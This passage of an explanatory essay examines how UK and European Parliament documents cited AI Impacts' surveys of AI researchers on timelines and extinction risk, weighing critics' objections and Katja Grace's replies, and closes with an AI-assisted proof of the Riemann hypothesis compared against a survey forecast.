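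Twelve paragraphs later, the Office writes that surveys from 2011 to 2022 gave dates between 2040 and 2068 for a 50% likelihood of human-level AI. This range has no note of its own, so readers have to guess which surveys supplied the two ends. Both of Grace's surveys gave a date of about 2060 for high-level machine intelligence, which falls inside the range, but their dates for full automation of labour were in the 22nd century, far outside it. The Office seems to have used only the question about tasks, so anyone who repeats "2040 to 2068" as the range of expert opinion leaves out the later dates from the same surveys.

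The range also makes researchers seem to agree more than they do, because each survey contributes a single summary date. The Office acknowledges "significant inter-subject variation" and adds that the experts it had spoken to gave dates for a first artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks) from 2025 to 2070 to never. It says in a note that these experts were not a representative sample.

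The Office also points out that many people who expect AGI soon have a commercial interest in it. That is arguably a reason to pay more attention to surveys of the wider field, whatever their faults, though the Office doesn't argue this.

Little in the annex depends on the survey range. The Office thought that a focus on AGI might be unproductive, since a model can be dangerous without matching people at everything. To help policymakers plan, it described five scenarios for 2030, built from workshops and combinations of the main uncertainties. In one, a company launches a service it calls AGI as 2030 approaches, about ten years before the early end of the survey range. In another, AI disappoints and investors move on. The Office stresses that these are not predictions, and policymakers can plan with them without deciding which survey date is right.

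### Existential risk in Annex A

Paragraphs 86 to 88 of the annex discuss existential risk, which the Office defines as a risk of human extinction or societal collapse. They contain no survey figures. The Office writes that there is too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI that is misaligned or inadequately controlled, and that many experts consider the likelihood very low.

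In the web version of this passage, the note numbers appear to be one higher than the matching numbers in the reference list. If so, notes 110 to 114 refer to the 2023 statement on extinction, a CNN interview, Mitchell's fact-check, a collection of expert reactions from the Science Media Centre, and the article by Bender and Hanna. If the numbers are correct as printed, the notes include an overview of catastrophic AI risks instead of the statement. Either way, the Office cites a criticism of the survey's best-known claim without citing the survey.

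The annex also reproduces a scale that British intelligence analysts use to put probabilities into words. On this scale, up to 5% is a "remote chance" and 10–20% is "highly unlikely". The Office writes in its executive summary that many experts see an existential threat from AI as "highly unlikely". It may not have been using the scale there, since it was summarising other people's opinions. If it was, the phrase would match the 2022 survey's median of 10% for loss of control, and the Office would have been describing as "highly unlikely" the same probability that Klein found hard to fathom in the New York Times.

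### The European Parliament study

Two years earlier, *Artificial Intelligence diplomacy* (Franke, 2021) had cited the 2016 survey. Ulrike Franke, of the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations, wrote the study for the European Parliament's special committee on AI. Like the UK papers, it has a disclaimer separating her opinions from the institution's official position. The study covers six ways AI might change the balance of power between states, the last of which is the possible development of AGI.

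Franke used the survey to argue that AGI should not be dismissed as science fiction. She wrote that a large survey of machine learning experts "found in 2018" a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans in all tasks in 45 years. She included the probability, which several headlines in 2017 had dropped. But she gave no caveat about the method and left out the much later date for automating all jobs. Citing 2018 could also mislead readers, because the 45 years run from 2016, when Grace's team asked the questions.

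A more serious problem is that two of Franke's footnotes appear to be swapped. Franke next mentions another survey, in which experts put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome for humanity at about one in three. That finding comes from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, but its footnote cites Grace's paper, while the footnote for the 45-year forecast cites Müller and Bostrom. Anyone who followed the footnotes would think Grace's respondents were much gloomier than they were, since their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5%.

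The mistake only slightly weakens Franke's argument. She thought the most likely danger was that a state might strike first because it believed, perhaps from a rumour, that a rival was close to AGI. She pointed out that this could happen even if nobody ever built AGI. Her five key recommendations, which include a European security commission on AI and closer work with the United States, don't mention AGI or depend on when it might be built.

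### Other official documents

AI Impacts has kept a list of citations of its work since 2016. The only government or parliamentary documents it lists as citing the surveys are the UK discussion paper and Franke's study. The list on Grace's website has the same two. Both lists are selective, and neither has a separate entry for Annex A, which cites two of the surveys. AI Impacts last updated its list in January 2024, so it can't show whether later publications, such as the International AI Safety Reports that began that year, cite the surveys.

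Two other entries show less use of the surveys by international bodies than they might suggest. AI Impacts lists a 2022 paper from the United Nations Department of Economic and Social Affairs for citing its work on computing power and the brain, rather than the surveys. The OECD Forum reposted the BBC's 2017 article on the automation of jobs, which brought the 2016 survey to the forum's readers as journalism rather than OECD analysis.

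Official writing on loss of control has since drawn on other sources. The House of Lords Library prepared a briefing for a debate on 8 January 2026 about keeping advanced AI safe and controllable. The briefing said that experts disagree about when, if ever, AI systems that actively undermine human control will become a significant risk. It relied mainly on the 2025 International AI Safety Report, the AI Security Institute and Annex A, and did not cite Grace's surveys. The pages it cited from Annex A cover existential risk and contain no survey results, so the briefing did not give peers the range of dates that appears earlier in the annex.

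The briefing also quotes the Bletchley Declaration, which the governments at the 2023 summit signed a week after the two UK papers came out. In the quoted passage, they warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and called the rate of change in AI "rapid and uncertain". They gave no date or probability. The papers may have informed the people who negotiated that wording, as the department intended, but nothing in the declaration suggests that the survey figures influenced it.

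## Grace on using the results, and her critics

Grace makes weaker claims about the forecasts than many who have quoted them. In the October 2025 FAQ from AI Impacts, she responds to the objection that even experts have no sound technical basis for predicting the future of AI. She agrees that the forecasts are probably not reliable, but gives two reasons to listen to researchers' guesses anyway.

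The first is that people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. If that were true, the public could reasonably feel reassured. The surveys show that it's false, and Grace thinks this is a reason to investigate the concern seriously. Her argument only requires that some researchers are worried. In 2023 about 1,560 respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Even if everyone who didn't respond thought the chance was zero, those 1,560 would still be over 8% of the 18,459 researchers with working email addresses.

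Her second reason is that guessing is unavoidable. A government that rushes a technology or regulates it carefully is already guessing how large the benefits and harms will be. Grace would rather use a trustworthy quantitative model where one exists, but otherwise she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever has to decide.

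This is harder to establish, because it depends on how well AI researchers forecast. In the journal article, Grace and colleagues note that subject experts have often forecast poorly, and that their respondents disagreed too widely for many of them to be close to the truth. The average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate, but the team leaves open whether this one is. They recommend combining the survey with other evidence, such as past trends, economic models, prediction markets and professional forecasts.

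Grace wants people to treat the forecasts as "rough estimates" and to respond with urgent, more dedicated analysis rather than act on the exact numbers. British officials did something similar in 2023, two years before she wrote this, when they planned for several AI scenarios without choosing a date.

She also warns that shortening the results to "risk of extinction" can mislead. Her team worded the questions broadly to cover any outcome that effectively ends humanity, even if some people survive, so nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. Grace sees some evidence that the share is low, because some respondents wrote about other catastrophes in their comments, and AI researchers she hears from commonly worry more about other things. Her own team also used the shorthand in the journal article, published the same month, which has a section headed "How Likely Is AI to Cause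 Human Extinction?"

### "Half of AI researchers"

In 2023 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell fact-checked the claim, by then common in the press, that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. According to Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, she pointed out that only 81 people had given an estimate that high. They were half of the 162 people who answered the 2022 survey's question about losing control of AI systems.

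In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin put the question's response rate at 4%, because AI Impacts had invited 4,271 people and 162 answered it. But that counts everyone who never saw the question as having declined to answer it. Grace replies that her team chose at random who would see each question, so a small group still represents all the respondents. With 162 people, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way.

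Dropouts are a bigger problem for the 2022 figure, because the extinction-type questions come near the end of the survey and only 73% of respondents finished it that year. Grace was referring to the 2023 survey when she said that hardly anyone dropped out.

The 2023 survey addresses the complaint about small numbers, because four times as many people got the question about losing control. Of those, 51% gave at least 10%, compared with 47% and 41% for the other two versions. So it is fair to write that about half of respondents gave at least 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. The extra respondents don't establish the larger claim that half of AI researchers would do so.

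Sundin also objected that writers had picked the version with the higher estimate, and he showed how easily someone could do the opposite. On the general question about long-run effects, 110 of 559 people thought an extremely good outcome was at least 50% likely, while 50 thought the same of an extremely bad one. He concluded that the survey was one data point among many, which people should neither ignore nor make central to an argument, and this is close to Grace's own advice.

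Techdirt added that it was "not a coincidence" that no peer-reviewed journal had published the 2022 survey. A peer-reviewed journal has since published it, and Grace points out that a journal had already accepted the nearly identical 2016 survey. Peer reviewers who check a survey's method still can't tell how the people who didn't respond would have answered.

### The 85% who did not respond

In January 2024, Scientific American reported doubts about who takes such surveys. Margaret Mitchell (not Melanie Mitchell), chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, was invited but didn't take part, because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that the respondents were therefore "more junior people".

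She was right about who takes part, as Grace and colleagues found that researchers with over 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as invitees in general. But those who did respond held similar opinions to the rest. 59% of them gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, compared with 58% of all respondents. Experience made more of a difference, and the share was 48% among respondents who had spent at least 20 years in their field.

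Mitchell also objected that the team had left out conferences on AI ethics. Adding four venues in 2023 barely changed the results, but none of the four specialises in ethics, so this doesn't test her point.

A more common suspicion is that people who fear AI are more willing to take the survey. Grace thinks this is probably true, but that there are too few of them to matter. AI Impacts kept its 2023 invitation vague, although the email included links to earlier surveys and some of the team's names. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything. About 95% of those who started reached the end, so hardly anyone can have quit because of the questions about extinction.

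Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, meaning that the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. They are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey out of passion for AI safety, yet their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. So safety enthusiasts can't be the reason the median is that high.

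The median was 9% among people who had thought about the subject a lot. (The journal article's appendix also has a table in which 71% of this group put extremely bad outcomes above 10%. The next table gives a median of 5% for what seems to be the same group, so one of them is presumably wrong.)

But all these opinions come from people who took the survey, and nearly 15,700 others with working email addresses didn't respond. The team used public information to compare random samples of respondents and non-respondents, and found that women, people working in industry and people in Asia were underrepresented. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates of the risk, so correcting for that region's underrepresentation would raise the result. The comparison doesn't show whether some people didn't respond because they find talk of extinction silly.

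Some people do decline because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he had declined after reading the questions. In 2024 Grace included a link where people could explain why they didn't want to take part. Only 12 did, and two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. She writes that about 10% of non-respondents might have such motives, though she doubts it, and that the effect would be small.

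A rough calculation narrowly supports her. Suppose that 10% of non-respondents would have given extremely bad outcomes a probability below 5%, and that the rest would have answered as the respondents did. The share giving at least 5% would then fall from 58% to 53%, and the median would stay at 5%. If that group were 16% of non-respondents, the median would fall below 5%. Two out of 12 is 17%, slightly above that threshold, but a sample of 12 is too small to settle the question.

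The exact figure of 5% is therefore less certain than the finding that many researchers see a real risk. Grace sensibly suggests paying some invitees much more than $50 to see how the results change.

### Loaded questions and distant guesses

Dietterich complained that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some, including the general question about long-run effects, required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. But the extinction-type questions contain no such assumption, and their medians were similar. When estimating dates, respondents could also answer "never", which the team recorded as 100 million years.

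The questions themselves may make extinction seem plausible, and this is harder to rule out. Grace notes that half of respondents rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. That should reduce any such effect, but she doesn't say whether those people gave lower estimates than the other half.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the survey and later regretted it. He objected that its questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen, and that such vague ideas serve as a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. Grace replied that the different concerns "all add together as an emphasis to be careful". Her survey also included questions about more immediate harms, which supports her reply. Van Erven's criticism applies better to the press coverage, much of which left out the answers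 to those questions.

Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that funding for such work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She adds that much of the money goes to respondents, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias only to introduce bias for the funders' sake.

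This is a reasonable answer to the charge of deliberate bias. A more likely problem is that the people who think to ask about extinction, and who pay for the survey, already worry about it. The team has at least made its work easy to check by registering its analysis plan for the 2023 survey in advance and publishing the questions and anonymised answers.

Dietterich also doubted that most respondents "are performing a careful risk analysis", and wanted funding for research into each risk and benefit. Sundin similarly compared asking today's researchers about the dangers of human-level AI to asking the Wright brothers about the safety of jumbo jets. Grace wants more careful analysis too. She and Dietterich seem to disagree mainly about whether rough guesses are worth collecting in the meantime. Her argument that policymakers have to act on some assumption either way is a fair reason to collect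 the guesses, but not to trust them.

### The same question in another format

A 2023 study by Karger and colleagues raises a different doubt, about whether people who write "5%" mean it. They asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two ways. One group saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those given in the usual format. A reduction of that size would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million.

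Grace has several replies in the FAQ:

- Someone who believes the chance is tiny, but feels they should enter a whole number, would write 0% or 1% rather than 5%.
- Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if those answers also stood for minuscule chances.
- As far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and the lower answers may not be the more accurate ones.
- Respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers, whereas she would expect them to have come down if reflection had this effect.

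The first two are good answers to the idea that people are rounding up. But Karger's result may instead arise because people have no settled probability in mind and base their answers on the numbers they have just seen. In that case a respondent could sincerely answer 5% in one format and a tiny number in the other. Grace and colleagues are more cautious in the journal article, where they accept that a similar effect "might apply to our participants", although training in AI and mathematics may protect them.

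They also report a result from Karger and colleagues that is much closer to their own. AI experts in that project gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while forecasters with strong track records gave 0.38%. Grace's team already assigns different wordings at random, so it could test the "1 in X" format on AI researchers fairly easily.

### Why 3% does not contradict 5%

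O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (March 2026) that only 3% of AI researchers prioritise existential risk. They present this as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets in the media and policy. This is the University College London survey that Grace criticises in her FAQ, citing an earlier report on it. The numbers match (4,260 responses is 53% more than her 2,778), and the new paper cites her FAQ.

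Grace's criticism is partly fair. She puts the response rate for O'Donovan and colleagues' survey at 4%, against 15% for her own, while they report 7.6%. Her figure is based only on the answers they analysed, and theirs matches the number of people who started the survey. Based on completed surveys, the rates are about 5% for theirs and 14% for hers, so hers is still much higher. She also paid respondents, which O'Donovan's team did not.

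Her complaint that the London team wasn't open about how it chose people is not true of the 2026 paper. The researchers describe how they collected authors from four AI-related sections of a preprint repository and invited 99,516 of them at random. They acknowledge that those who responded are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

The two surveys' results could both be true, even if neither survey had any flaws. The London team asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers into categories. This measures what worries people most, not how likely they think it is. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. In Grace's survey, misinformation was also the scenario that the most people thought deserved serious concern.

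The 3% is also misleadingly low, because the answers were so scattered that even the largest category, malicious use, had only 10.6%. The team counted existential risk (3.4%), alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately, though all three overlap with Grace's questions. Together they come to at most 8.4%, about the same as misinformation at 8.8%.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. The 3% figure is weak evidence for that, especially since 51% of the same respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. It better supports Grace's caveat that AI researchers often care more about problems other than extinction.

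### A forecast for 2050

A question about mathematics illustrates why Grace warns against relying on exact dates. In October 2023 her team asked AI researchers when an AI system, given a list of long-standing unsolved problems, could "solve one without more input from humans". The examples included the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions (one since solved) that each carry a $1 million prize. Grace and colleagues reported a 50% chance of this happening by 2050, the latest such date for any of the tasks.

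On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859 and is one of the Millennium Prize problems. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge published 17 million lines of computer-checkable proof, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

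The proof came 24 years before the date the survey gave, but it doesn't quite match the survey's task because it involved more human input than the question allowed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search himself, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Williams also mentions that in September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another on the prize list. If OpenAI's system worked without further help, it would have met the survey's condition two months before the Riemann proof.

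A forecast of a 50% chance by 2050 allows for some chance of success much sooner, so one early result can't show that the forecast was unreasonable. It is also only one task, and a striking one. But anyone who had planned around 2050 would have been badly unprepared. Since the survey question was about feasibility, whether or not any lab had tried, AI has probably reached this milestone or come very close.
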